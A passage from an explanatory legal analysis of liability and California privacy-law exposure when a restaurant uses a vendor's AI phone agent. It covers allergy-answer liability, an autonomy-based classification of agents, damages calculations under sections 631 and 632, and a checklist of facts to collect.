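In version D, if the restaurant knew that a sauce maker was paying the vendor and still let the agent answer allergy questions about that sauce, the caller has a better case that the restaurant was careless. If the vendor hid the payments, most of the blame is the vendor's, but the restaurant would still have to pay under the servant comparison.

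### A classification by autonomy

Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, propose a different way to sort AI agents, using five levels based on how general an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can access. As a rule of thumb, users would bear most of the liability at levels 1 to 3, where they are more clearly in charge. Developers would bear more of it at levels 4 and 5.

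All four versions would probably get the same fairly low level, because each only takes phone orders from a fixed menu. The scheme therefore doesn't distinguish the vendor in version A from the vendor in version D, and it doesn't help with the third-party question, which it wasn't meant to answer. For the injury, it suggests that the restaurant, which is the "user" here, is responsible.

But assigning a single level to the whole agent may hide differences in control. The restaurant controls the menu and the prices, but it cannot check each answer about allergies before the caller hears it. If liability should follow control, as Soder and her co-authors argue, the vendor should bear some of the cost of a wrong answer. They also warn against applying this principle too strictly, because people might then deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly, expecting someone else to pay.

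They base the scheme on British law for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays the injured person promptly and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A rule like that would help the allergic caller more than any classification, and the last three columns of the table would then matter only to the companies and their insurers.

### What 2,000 calls could cost

SB 690 left the statutory award of $5,000 per violation unchanged, as the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) confirms. If every one of the 2,000 recorded calls is a violation, the exposure is:

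2,000 calls × $5,000 = $10 million a month

That becomes $120 million over the one-year time limit for these claims. In version C, the whole section 631 claim could depend on whether the judge prefers the capability test or the extension test.

The calculation assumes one violation per call. Plaintiff Magazine's *California's Invasion of Privacy Act* cites a 2017 federal ruling that supports this count. TCPAWorld's *Another Ewing Victory* (2024) describes a case in which a court awarded $25,000 for five recorded calls, but the defendants never appeared, so nobody argued for a lower count.

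Another method is to count people. Users of Flo, a period-tracking app, sued Meta and asked for $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). If 800 people made the restaurant's 2,000 calls, this method would give $4 million.

To win under section 631, a plaintiff must prove not only the vendor's status but also that the vendor deliberately read her call in transit, or tried to, without her consent. She must also have been in California during the call, according to Plaintiff Magazine. In federal court she needs a concrete injury as well. Rulings in favor of chat vendors may not help the vendor of a phone agent, because Judge Illston thought that software that talks to the caller raises a different question from software that copies an online chat.

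To recover the full $10 million, she would have to prove all this for everyone who called. That was possible in *Frasco v. Flo Health* (2025) because the evidence was similar for all users. New users had to complete the same survey about their periods, and everyone received the same privacy disclosures. Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California upheld a jury's verdict that Meta had unlawfully obtained the information. The restaurant's callers also all hear the same greeting, but they then say different things, such as ordering a pizza or only asking when the restaurant closes.

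The Flo jury decided the case under section 632, which covers recording confidential conversations, after Judge Donato refused to let the section 631 claim proceed as a class action. Section 632 may be easier to use against the restaurant's agent too, because it also applies to participants who secretly record their own calls. A caller in version C could sue under it without settling which third-party test is right. Even in version A she could sue the restaurant, because it recorded her without telling her, but in version B she would have no claim under section 632 because there is no recording.

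But she would have to show that the call was confidential. In *Taylor*, Judge Illston contrasted Taylor's card number and personal details with the ordinary product inquiries in a case about Home Depot. A caller who orders a pizza and pays cash at the door might fail to show that. If 1,200 of the 2,000 callers gave card numbers and only their calls counted as confidential, the potential liability under section 632 would be $6 million.

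Companies usually settle for much less than the statutory maximum. The claim against Meta could be worth billions of dollars. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that a judge said he would approve a $59.5 million settlement of claims that a menstrual app had shared users' data with Google.

### Which facts to collect

Someone classifying a real system should collect the following facts, listed roughly in order of how much they change the answer. Either of the first two can settle the third-party question under all three tests.

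1. Does any outside company receive the call? If none does, the vendor is not a third party under any test. Ask an engineer, and include remote maintenance logins and any company that supplies the underlying model.
2. Does the vendor use the calls for itself? If it does, it is a third party under every test. Check for training, memory that other clients share, advertising, and payments from product makers. The vendor's website and privacy policy are a good place to start, since plaintiffs' lawyers will read them too.
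3. Could the vendor's staff or systems use the calls? This matters most for a system like version C. Find out what the vendor keeps and for how long, who can log in, and who holds the encryption keys.
4. What do callers hear before they start talking? A caller's consent defeats a section 631 claim whichever test applies, so the notice should name the vendor and describe how it uses calls. It is risky to assume that callers who recognize a machine also know about the company behind it. Users of Gen Digital's browser extension made that distinction and lost, as Inside Class Actions reports, but they had installed the extension themselves.
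5. Who controls what the agent says about ingredients? This affects who pays for a wrong answer. Find out who writes the agent's instructions, who updates the ingredient list, and whether the agent passes allergy questions to a person.
6. What does the contract forbid, and has the restaurant ever checked? This matters under privacy law and when the two companies divide a loss.
7. How many calls come from people in California, and what do callers reveal? The vendor's status does not depend on this, but the size of a claim does. Count separately the calls in which people give card numbers or discuss their health.
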